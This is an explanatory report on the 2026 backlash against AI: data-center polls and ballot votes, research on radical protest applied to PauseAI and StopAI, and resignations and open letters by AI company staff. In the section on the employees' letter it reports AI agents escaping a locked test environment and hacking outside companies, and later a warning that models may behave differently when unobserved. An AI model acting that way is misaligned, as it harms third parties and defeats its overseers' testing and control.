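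Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), based on a survey taken at about the same time as Gallup's, found only 49% opposed to new data centers in their area. Its question did not specify AI, and it let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed construction, an option Gallup did not offer. Perhaps a fifth of Americans lean against a local data center when they have to choose but would otherwise stay neutral. They might vote against one but are unlikely to give up their free time to collect signatures.

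By July, opposition to new local data centers in the Annenberg survey had risen to 61%, including 44% who were strongly opposed. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed, and opposition was highest among Democrats. Adults under 30 were the most opposed age group, at 70%.

The AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute interviewed 3,424 adults that July and published the results in September. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reported that 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 38% to 60%. About half of Americans thought data centers would bring at least some benefit in jobs and technological progress. Most people in both parties wanted data centers to pay for electric grid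 upgrades and use clean energy, and supported limits on how many data centers companies could build.

Those answers leave room for compromise, since a person can want fewer data centers, better terms for those that are built, and the jobs that come with them. According to *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026), 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, but most new ones are planned for rural areas. Companies are therefore bringing them to many people who have never lived near one.

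### The ballot contests of November 2026

Campaigners turned to ballot measures partly because other routes had failed. In Maine, for example, the governor vetoed a statewide moratorium. In March, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* listed only five local votes planned for 2026, but 41 were held on November 3. Bonatesta (2026) recorded their subjects and results in *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

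| What voters decided on | Contests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centers only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Passed |
| Voter approval for certain large developments | 2 | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Passed |
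| Non-binding statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning of land for industrial use | 4 | Failed |
| Permission for data centers on a particular area of land | 1 | Failed |
| Outline terms for a village's talks with a developer | 1 | Failed |
| Review of certain developments, including data centers | 1 | Failed |

Opponents of development won every contest except the last, in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters there rejected an extra review for several kinds of development, which doesn't necessarily mean they wanted a data center. The wording each side chose made no difference to who won. In Illinois, voters agreed with both statements against data centers and rejected all five in favor.

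But the 41 contests were not independent tests. Ohio held 21, including four in one city, Wilmington. Nine of the 41 were non-binding. The contests were in only ten states, and MultiState, a government relations firm, notes that just 23 states allow citizens to put statewide measures on the ballot. Places usually voted because a project was already in dispute or because enough people cared to gather signatures. Towns that wanted a data center, or didn't mind one, had little reason to hold a vote.

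Although these places were self-selected, most of their voters had come out for a midterm election and found the question on their ballots, so the results are good evidence of what majorities there wanted. The results are also roughly what one would expect from Gallup's poll, because if seven in ten Americans oppose a local data center, opponents should win most votes almost anywhere. The 41 contests can't show how many other communities would organize a vote, or how people elsewhere would vote on a generous offer, such as one with lower taxes and a new school.

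In Mills's Newsweek article, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that places restricting data centers showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans, "at least in their votes". National polls find a wider gap. In a July Politico poll described in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 53% of Kamala Harris voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. Both findings can be true if a real proposal nearby matters more to Republicans than a hypothetical one.

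### Whether people object to AI or to the building

The Annenberg survey offers the best evidence that people object mainly to the data centers themselves rather than to AI. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in about four months, while the share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country changed little, from 42% in the spring to 39%. Frequent AI users were also much less likely than nonusers to be pessimistic about it (29% against 54%), yet 60% of them opposed a local data center, almost as many as the 64% of nonusers. If dislike of AI were driving the opposition, the two groups should have differed far more.

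When Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Others mentioned pollution, traffic, better uses for the land or higher bills. Concerns about AI itself appeared mainly in the remaining answers. But people tend to give reasons that sound respectable, and a complaint about water is easier to defend at a zoning hearing than a feeling that the world is changing too fast.

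Searchlight Institute's *When it Comes to Energy Policy, Voters are Most Worried About Costs* (2026) compared voters' views of different kinds of construction. More voters called building data centers for AI a bad thing than a good thing, by a margin of 37 points. The margin was 39 points for data centers that run online services such as cloud storage. Voters favored steel mills and smelters by 21 points. The connection to AI therefore doesn't seem to make data centers any less popular, but something makes them less popular than smelters, which also use a great deal of power and are noisy.

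Jobs may be part of the answer. Brent Buchanan, the Republican pollster, heard people in focus groups describe data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the buildings would help companies spy on them. When told that data centers also run satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more. These secondhand accounts of a few conversations can't show how common such views are. But they fit the Searchlight result, because a steel mill offers local people work and makes something they can picture.

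Distance and ownership matter too. Nancy Antunes, a retired Democrat in Massachusetts, told the Associated Press that "decisions are being made for the company, not for the community". In Searchlight's poll, 71% of voters said that a data center's owners should pay for its electricity, and 7% wanted all customers to share the cost. Yet when voters chose one policy to lower their energy bills, 11% picked a ban on data centers, behind limits on utility profits and an end to the war in Iran. Many people seem to resent the prospect of subsidizing a rich company but not to believe that data centers are the main cause of their bills.

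Persily cautioned against dismissing objections about water and electricity as irrational, but argued that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. He linked that anxiety to long-standing distrust of technology companies and to AI executives' own warnings about job losses. The cloud storage result doesn't rule this out, because after two years of news about AI, many voters may hear "data center" and think of AI even when a pollster describes another use. Overall, the evidence favors local costs and distrust of the companies over fear of the technology as explanations for the opposition. To separate these causes, a pollster could describe the same building to different people as an AI data center, a storage site for hospital records or a warehouse, and vary who owned it and who paid for the power.

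Opponents in Poland describe their motives in similar terms. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Bunt przeciw centrom danych wpłynął na wybory w USA* (2026), authorities in Piaseczno, near Warsaw, approved a data center 35 meters from the nearest house, with 49 backup generators and tanks for 1.3 million liters of diesel. Residents found out when a fence went up around the site. They called a protest outside the Polish parliament for November 6, as part of a campaign for a moratorium on large data centers across Europe. Tomasz Ciechomski, whose neighborhood association joined them, said they were not trying to stop technological development, but that its costs could not be local while its profits were global. West Germans made similar arguments at proposed reactor sites in the 1970s.

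### What residents and safety advocates share

Residents and AI safety advocates both want companies to slow down, and both object when a company makes a decision that affects everyone else without consulting them. The 2025 statement on superintelligence demanded "strong public buy-in", and Antunes was asking for much the same thing on a smaller scale. The two groups also share a practical interest, because companies need data centers to train more powerful systems, and widespread local opposition could make that training slower and more expensive.

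Residents and safety advocates disagree about what would count as success. Many residents will be satisfied if a developer moves a project to the next county, recycles its water and pays for its own power, but none of this addresses an advocate's fears about what a company might train inside the building. Residents are also at least as hostile to cloud storage, which most safety advocates have no reason to oppose. The campaigners who wrote in In These Times said they were "not afraid of AI or technology", only of the version that large corporations were selling.

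It is also unclear how much local victories slow AI down. Data Center Watch's published totals don't show how much of the blocked capacity companies later built somewhere else. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic communications adviser, opposed a national ban and pointed out that parts of the country are looking for economic development. As long as such places exist, a company that loses in one town can try to build in one of them.

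An alliance is still possible if each side is open about its aims. A safety group could help residents read a permit application or find a lawyer, and residents could give a national campaign credibility. But they would have to agree on what to ask for. Janesville's new rule requires a referendum based on a project's cost, regardless of what its computers do. A $400 million data center on the old General Motors site would not need one, even if a company used it to train the kind of system that safety advocates fear most.

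## How radical protest affects moderate AI safety groups

AI safety advocates can't stop a more powerful AI system at a zoning hearing, and a few of them have broken the law to get attention. On February 22, 2025, members of the group StopAI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. StopAI is tiny, but arrests make news, so people who know little about AI safety may judge the whole cause by StopAI's actions.

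Sociologists call a movement's more extreme groups its radical flank. The radical flank effect is how these groups raise or lower support for the moderate ones. Radicals may make moderates seem reasonable by comparison, or they may convince the public that everyone in the movement is a fanatic. Haines allows in *Radical Flank Effects* that both can happen at once, which makes sense because foundations and voters may react differently to the same riot.

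### Money for civil rights groups

In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines published the first systematic test of the idea, using the finances of seven American civil rights organizations between 1957 and 1970. He measured their "exogenous income", the money they received from outside supporters such as foundations, companies, churches, unions and the government. Southern Changes (1990), reviewing the book that followed, described Haines as challenging a popular belief that Black radicals had done the civil rights movement more harm than good.

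Moderate groups such as the National Urban League received much more outside money in the late 1960s, when Black Power activists became prominent and riots broke out in many cities. Two organizations that had turned more militant, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality, lost outside support. Donors who wanted racial progress but not revolution apparently looked for safer groups to fund.

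The timing is consistent with radicals having caused the increase, but doesn't prove it. Peaceful campaigns and new civil rights laws also made the movement more respectable in those years. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a group may turn radical because a moderate rival is winning all the attention and money.

Donors may also react to radical protest differently from voters. The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated in 2020 that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans in 1968, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. If Haines and Wasow are both right, the same unrest increased donations to moderate civil rights groups while also winning votes for their opponents.

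Chenoweth and Schock (2017) review several similar claims that radicals helped moderates, including in the labor movement. In their own study of 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns, most of them against governments or occupying powers, they found no overall benefit from armed groups fighting for the same cause. Peaceful campaigns tended to have lower public participation when there was also an armed struggle, and lower participation reduced their chance of success.

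### Radical tactics and radical demands

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence, but they use invented groups. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 Americans in total. Each participant read about two groups from the same movement. The researchers randomly varied the first group's tactics and demands, but everyone read the same description of the second, moderate group.

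The first experiment concerned animal rights and had 1,116 participants, split evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. In the radical version, activists blocked the entrances to meat companies' offices, threw blood and entrails on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. In the moderate version, they held marches and public lessons. The second experiment, which the researchers registered in advance, concerned climate change and had 1,656 participants. Its radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

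The table shows how participants rated the moderate group, depending on what they had read about the other group. The last column shows each difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers varied.

| Rating of the moderate group | Scale | Other group used moderate tactics | Other group used radical tactics | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights | 7-point | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
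| Identification, animal rights | 7-point | 4.09 | 4.44 | 0.19 |
| Support, climate | 100-point | 69.31 | 73.15 | 0.14 |
| Identification, climate | 100-point | 53.78 | 59.02 | 0.17 |
| Willingness to act, climate | 100-point | 48.88 | 53.13 | 0.13 |

All five differences favor the moderates, but all are small. If we randomly chose one person who had read about radical tactics and one who hadn't, a gap of 0.14 standard deviations means the first would be more supportive of the moderate group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Willingness to act also meant only that people said they would attend an event or sign a petition.

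Radical demands helped the moderates less than radical tactics did. In the animal rights experiment, they led people to identify slightly more with the moderate group, but not to support it more. In the climate experiment, some participants read that the first group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The difference in demands had no significant effect on any rating of the moderate group. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders pay more attention to what activists do than to what they ask for.

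In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics, such as blocking doors and splashing blood, lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 on the seven-point scale. A radical demand lowered support for the group that made it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice as large a drop.

StopAI combines unpopular tactics with an extreme demand, and the results by condition hint that moderates benefit least from this combination. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group's tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when its demand was moderate, but by only 0.05 when it wanted to end all human use of animals. The climate experiment showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with increases of 5.1 points for a moderate demand and 2.6 for an extreme one. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the pattern may be due to chance.

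### The activist's dilemma

An earlier project with two of the same researchers seems to point the other way. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments, three of them preregistered, on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. They counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others or highly disruptive, according to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Participants who read about extreme protests, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property, identified less with the movement and supported it less. In five of the six experiments, they also supported its central cause less.

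The researchers called this the activist's dilemma, because the actions that win publicity also lose support. Activists may not notice the loss of support. In an earlier version of the work, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, self-described political activists were willing to use extreme tactics partly because they expected those tactics to win public support.

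### A real campaign on a British motorway

Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days in November 2022. Ostarek and colleagues (2024), working with Social Change Lab, surveyed 1,415 people before and after the campaign. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental group, and supported it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53% in two weeks.

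This is better evidence than an online survey about an invented group, because a real blockade delayed drivers and drew furious newspaper coverage. But nobody could randomly assign people to hear about the blockade, and a United Nations climate summit took place in Egypt during the same weeks. Someone who began following climate news that month might have become more aware of Just Stop Oil and warmer toward Friends of the Earth without the first causing the second.

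*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (2026) concluded that the group had not turned the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies. The group's effect on support for the climate movement and on the state's treatment of protesters was harder to determine.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured support for different groups. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff measured support for the movement that had staged the extreme protest, while Simpson and colleagues measured support for a separate group that had not. The same protest can lower a person's opinion of Just Stop Oil and raise their opinion of Friends of the Earth.

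The studies still conflict on whether radical protest reduces support for the wider cause. Support fell in most of Feinberg's experiments but not in Simpson's, possibly because Simpson's participants always had a moderate group they could support, while someone who reads only about vandals has no other group through which to support animal rights.

Results also vary between similar experiments. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants a fake newspaper article about a protest with or without a radical wing. The radicals raised support for the moderates among 485 people in a British study about university catering, but only lowered support for themselves among 455 people in an American study about fracking. American participants who already sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics, so the effect may be largest among the people a movement hopes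 to recruit.

Simpson and colleagues admit that their design favored a good result for moderates. Participants read about one group directly after the other, which encouraged them to compare the two. In real life, someone may hear about a blockade in March and a petition in September, and remember only that both were about AI. The researchers also expect opponents to conflate the groups deliberately, which they think could cancel or even reverse the benefit.

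None of these experiments used an AI group, so everything they imply about PauseAI and StopAI is an inference from other causes.

### PauseAI and StopAI

PauseAI wants an international agreement to halt development of the most powerful AI systems until researchers can show that they are safe. It holds protests, trains volunteers to contact lawmakers, and forbids them to break the law in its name. It has roughly 30 local groups in the United States and has held a 300-person march in London, which makes it small compared with most movements but large for AI safety. PauseAI and its US branch have raised money from individual donors, partly through the funding site Manifund.

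StopAI wants a permanent, worldwide ban, because its members believe AI will probably cause human extinction. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* describes a loosely organized group, based east of San Francisco, that uses nonviolent civil disobedience. Police have arrested several of its members since 2024 for blockades and other protests. The group has struggled to attract followers even in San Francisco, where much of the AI industry works, and about 20 people came to its press conference outside City Hall.

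The chained door led to StopAI's first trial. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but the protesters refused. In 2026 a jury found one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old retired professor, guilty of four misdemeanors. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns. Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's offices.

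The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for the defense. Kaufmyn said the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans", but the jurors had to decide whether she had trespassed, and they could have convicted her even if they agreed with Russell about AI.

Kaufmyn was apparently the first person to serve a sentence for an anti-AI protest. International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) called her the first person jailed for one, but Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco* reported that police had already booked another StopAI leader, Guido Reichstadter, for allegedly violating a similar order.

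Reichstadter had also gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in September 2025, while two other activists did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. The London strikers asked DeepMind's chief executive to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more powerful models if its competitors also stopped. Neither company gave in. Hunger strikes don't fit easily into the research, because Feinberg and colleagues defined extreme protest by its harm or disruption to others, and hunger strikers mainly harm themselves. The experiments described here are not enough to predict whether a passerby would find the act admirable or disturbing.

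Other groups have since adopted similar tactics. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reported that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours that August. StopAI has begun to shift its focus from AI companies to politicians. Kaufmyn wants to win over San Francisco's supervisors, starting with the board's president, whom she knows personally. City supervisors can't ban AI worldwide, but they have more reason to listen to residents than OpenAI does.

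### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas who had allegedly then gone to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

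Federal prosecutors charged the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home with attempting to destroy property using explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. Their complaint alleges that he traveled from Texas intending to kill the head of an AI company, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026). Local prosecutors added charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). No court had ruled on these allegations by July 8, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details about his mental health also emerged at that day's hearing.

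The safety groups quickly condemned the attack. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the day it happened. PauseAI and StopAI also said that the suspect had never been a member.

PauseAI had more to explain because some commentators were calling the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) disclosed that he had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Anyone can join the server, so this is weak evidence of a connection. Still, a group that recruits through an open chat server can't control who is later reported to be a supporter.

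The previous November, OpenAI had locked down its offices after threats that authorities linked to one of StopAI's founders, who had also missed a court hearing. StopAI said it had already expelled him, after he allegedly assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and had warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. Moderates' greatest fear about civil disobedience is this kind of case, in which a group committed to peaceful lawbreaking attracts or produces someone who isn't peaceful, though here the group also policed itself.

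The available polls can't show whether the attack changed opinion of either group, because none included questions about them by name both shortly before and shortly after it. Polls about AI in general offer only a rough check. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in September as in February, so the attack did not cause a lasting collapse in concern about AI, but the two polls could easily miss a change of two or three points. They also can't show whether people became less willing to join a protest or be seen with the organizers.

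### Whether the public can tell the groups apart

Moderate groups can benefit from a contrast with radical ones only if people can tell them apart. After the attack, Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, had to explain to readers that these were different organizations. A protest called "Stop the AI Race" makes the names even easier to confuse. Opponents have little reason to clarify the difference, and a White House adviser who denounces "doomer narratives" makes no distinction between a think tank and protesters staging a blockade.

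The animal rights experiment allows a rough estimate of how many people must be able to tell moderate groups from radical ones for the moderates to benefit from radical protest. On average, participants raised their support for the moderates by 0.24 points, while the radical tactics lowered support for the radicals by 0.95 points. Suppose people who can tell the groups apart respond to the moderates as participants did, and everyone else treats the moderates as if they had used the radical tactics themselves. If *s* is the share of people who can tell the groups apart, the moderates gain overall only if 0.24*s* is greater than 0.95(1 − *s*), so *s* must be above about 80%.

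The true threshold is probably lower, because most people who confuse the groups would blame the moderates for only part of what the radicals did. Even if they applied half the penalty, two-thirds of the public would still have to be able to tell the groups apart. Participants in the experiment had just read a description of each group and answered comprehension questions. Few Americans have been told that much about how PauseAI and StopAI differ.

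Most Americans have probably never heard of StopAI or PauseAI, in which case StopAI's effect on support for PauseAI is close to zero. Just Stop Oil was already widely known in Britain when Ostarek and colleagues ran their survey, and their result depended on people becoming more aware of it. If only one American in 20 knew about StopAI, and all of them could tell it from PauseAI, a gain of 0.24 points among those people would raise PauseAI's average support by about 0.01 points. StopAI doesn't yet have a large enough audience to make other groups look sensible or to ruin their reputation. Lawmakers' staff, journalists and donors are the likely exceptions, since they follow the subject and can more easily tell the groups apart, and Haines found his positive effect among donors.

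A violent attack differs from other radical protest because it reaches millions of people who have never heard of the moderate groups. They may learn at the same time that AI safety advocates exist and that one of them is accused of attempted murder. Simpson and colleagues studied threats and property damage by an organized group, so it would be reckless to conclude from their result that an attack on a person's home could help anyone.

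### Whether moderates gain by keeping their distance

Moderates can try to make their contrast with radicals clearer by criticizing them in public. Chenoweth and Schock cite research on the American women's movement which found that moderates who did this gained a hearing from political elites. Simpson and colleagues also expect public criticism to help, but they did not test it, because the moderate groups in their experiments said nothing about the radical ones.

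A moderate group's effort to distance itself from radicals is most believable if it began before an attack. PauseAI could point to a rule against illegal protest that was older than the attack, whereas a group that had cheered on blockades would have sounded as if it were protecting its reputation. But such a rule also excludes people willing to go to jail for the cause, who are often a movement's most committed members. A moderate group that denounces every sit-in also gives the sit-ins more publicity and insults volunteers who admire them. Condemning a firebombing is much easier because no safety group defends one.

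PauseAI is moderate only by comparison with StopAI. It is radical compared with an organization that wants companies to test their models and publish the results, because of what it demands rather than how it protests. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, a group's radical demands alone made no measurable difference to support for a more moderate group. PauseAI's marches are therefore unlikely to make mandatory testing look more sensible to the public, and campaigners for testing have little reason to worry about being associated with them. Legislators may respond differently because they bargain over demands. A bill for mandatory testing may look like a compromise to a legislator whose constituents are calling for a pause. The experiments measured how ordinary people felt about a group, so they can't confirm or exclude this.

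### When a pause stops being radical

Haines judges how radical a group is by how legitimate its aims, language and tactics seem to outsiders. A group can therefore become moderate without changing, if outsiders' views change. In 2023, no leading company accepted the demand for a pause in AI development, and many AI safety advocates opposed it. By late 2026, some company leaders and Senate candidates were calling for a slowdown or a pause.

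On October 20, 2026, activists held rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses to demand an AI pause until Congress sets rules. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that the organizer was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions had founded that summer. An organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke at the San Francisco rally, where other people held signs about water and data centers. Only about two dozen people came to that rally, roughly as many as StopAI gets. But within about two months of its launch, Irreplaceable held rallies across the country for a demand that, until recently, only a few safety advocates had made.

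It is unclear whether the radicals caused this. Activists often say that an extreme demand widens the range of ideas that politicians can discuss, and the order of events fits that theory. But it would also fit if the protests had made no difference, since AI advanced rapidly in those years and most Americans already thought it was moving too fast before they had heard of protesters chaining a door. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues support the activists' theory only slightly. A radical demand made people identify a little more with the moderate group in one of the two experiments, but it did not raise support for that group in either. However, participants read only one description, which is very different from hearing a demand repeated for three years.

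PauseAI should find it easier to get meetings now that powerful people talk about a "pause", but they may mean something much weaker by the word. The advocates who debated a pause in 2023 could not agree on what it meant, and a candidate can endorse one that begins only when China agrees or that lasts a few weeks. If Congress took up such a proposal, PauseAI would have to choose between supporting a measure it considers inadequate and opposing the only pause under consideration. StopAI would have an easier decision because it wants a permanent ban.

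## What happens when AI company staff and leaders voice alarm

During 2026, people who knew what OpenAI's unreleased models could do began to say that AI was advancing too fast. The protesters outside the company's offices had lacked that knowledge. Insiders who speak up help a movement a lot. They can explain how the technology works and which of a company's assurances are weak. If they give up money or a job to speak, listeners have reason to think they mean it. Open disagreement inside an industry also makes it harder for lobbyists to tell legislators that only uninformed people are worried.

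An insider's warning should change a listener's mind less if the insider was likely to give it anyway. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is seriously dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. If an engineer is three times as likely to resign in protest when the danger is real as when it isn't, a resignation should triple the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second resignation would triple them again, to 50%, if that engineer had reached the same conclusion independently, but it would add almost nothing if the engineer resigned only because a colleague had been persuasive.

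A thousand signatures can be weaker evidence than they seem if the signatories have the same friends. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) quoted Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who complained that much of the AI safety community "read the same stuff" and so made "correlated errors".

### The engineers who left General Electric

On February 2, 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, and said publicly that nuclear power was a serious danger to life. All three were experienced engineers in management jobs who had helped build reactors. Later that month they testified before the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy. Their experience made it hard for the industry to portray them as people who didn't understand reactors, as it had often done with other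 opponents.

The three joined an existing campaign for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear plants unless the legislature was satisfied that they were safe. Days before the June vote, the legislature passed a milder package that barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Voters then rejected the measure by about two to one, but no company has started building a nuclear plant in California since. The engineers deserve only part of the credit, because the measure's supporters had gathered the signatures for it before the engineers resigned, and rising costs were discouraging utilities across the country.

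Critics pointed out that all three men belonged to Creative Initiative, a spiritual group whose members were campaigning for the measure. Their resignations were therefore not three independent judgments, though the men could still have been right about reactors. They remained useful to the movement long after the vote, founding a consulting firm that advised state governments and critics of the industry, and helping the makers of *The China Syndrome*. That film, about a nuclear accident, opened 12 days before the one at Three Mile Island.

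### The employees' letter

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several disclosures that AI companies made before the July 2026 letter. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, it disclosed that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

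A week later, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by August 2.

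*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers wanted the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Their request was modest enough that someone who opposed any slowdown that summer could still have signed.

Company leaders also signed the letter, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". The letter was good evidence that many people at competing companies wanted a way to slow AI development, but it left open when anyone should use it.

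### The resignations

In early September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most computing-intensive stage of building a model. Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many executives and senior researchers voiced this fear in private but used milder words with the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

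Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning spread so widely when others had said much the same before. The response from people still at Anthropic probably helped, since an unhappy former employee is harder to dismiss when a senior colleague who has stayed publicly agrees with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, and admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

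In October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned. Robinson called colleagues capable and hard-working but said the company rushed from one launch to the next without taking enough care. Robinson wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. That same week, the company fired three employees, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

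A company could meet Robinson's demand by changing how it works, and a regulator could check whether it had. But Coxon objected to the race itself, which no company can end alone. Fortune (2026) described Coxon's warning as the first about AI to go truly mainstream, but criticized it for not saying what anyone should do. Coxon had nothing comparable to the ballot measure that the General Electric engineers could offer people who believed them.

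### What Amodei proposed

Later in September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its chip export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for competitors.

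Elon Musk responded that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also backed the call. Altman then clarified that pacing did not mean stopping, only that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". A company moving very fast could still claim to meet that standard, since outsiders can't see how fast it could have gone. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who works on making models more capable, thought pacing was too weak to limit the long-term risk. He warned that models were becoming so aware of their situation that researchers could no longer test how they behave when they think nobody is watching.

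In November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and host embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly AI systems could build their own successors by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help develop the next. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

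This more specific plan attracted less support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A company leader gives up almost nothing by agreeing that everyone should go slower, but a 90-day wait would delay a particular product.

### How staff changed the plans of OpenAI's president

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes candidates who favor strict AI regulation. They had given half of it by the time employees began to object. At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, to explain OpenAI's relationship with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the super PAC.

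Later that month, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times first reported the message on September 30, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Brockman withheld the second $25 million but did not take any money back, and he left open the possibility of donating later.

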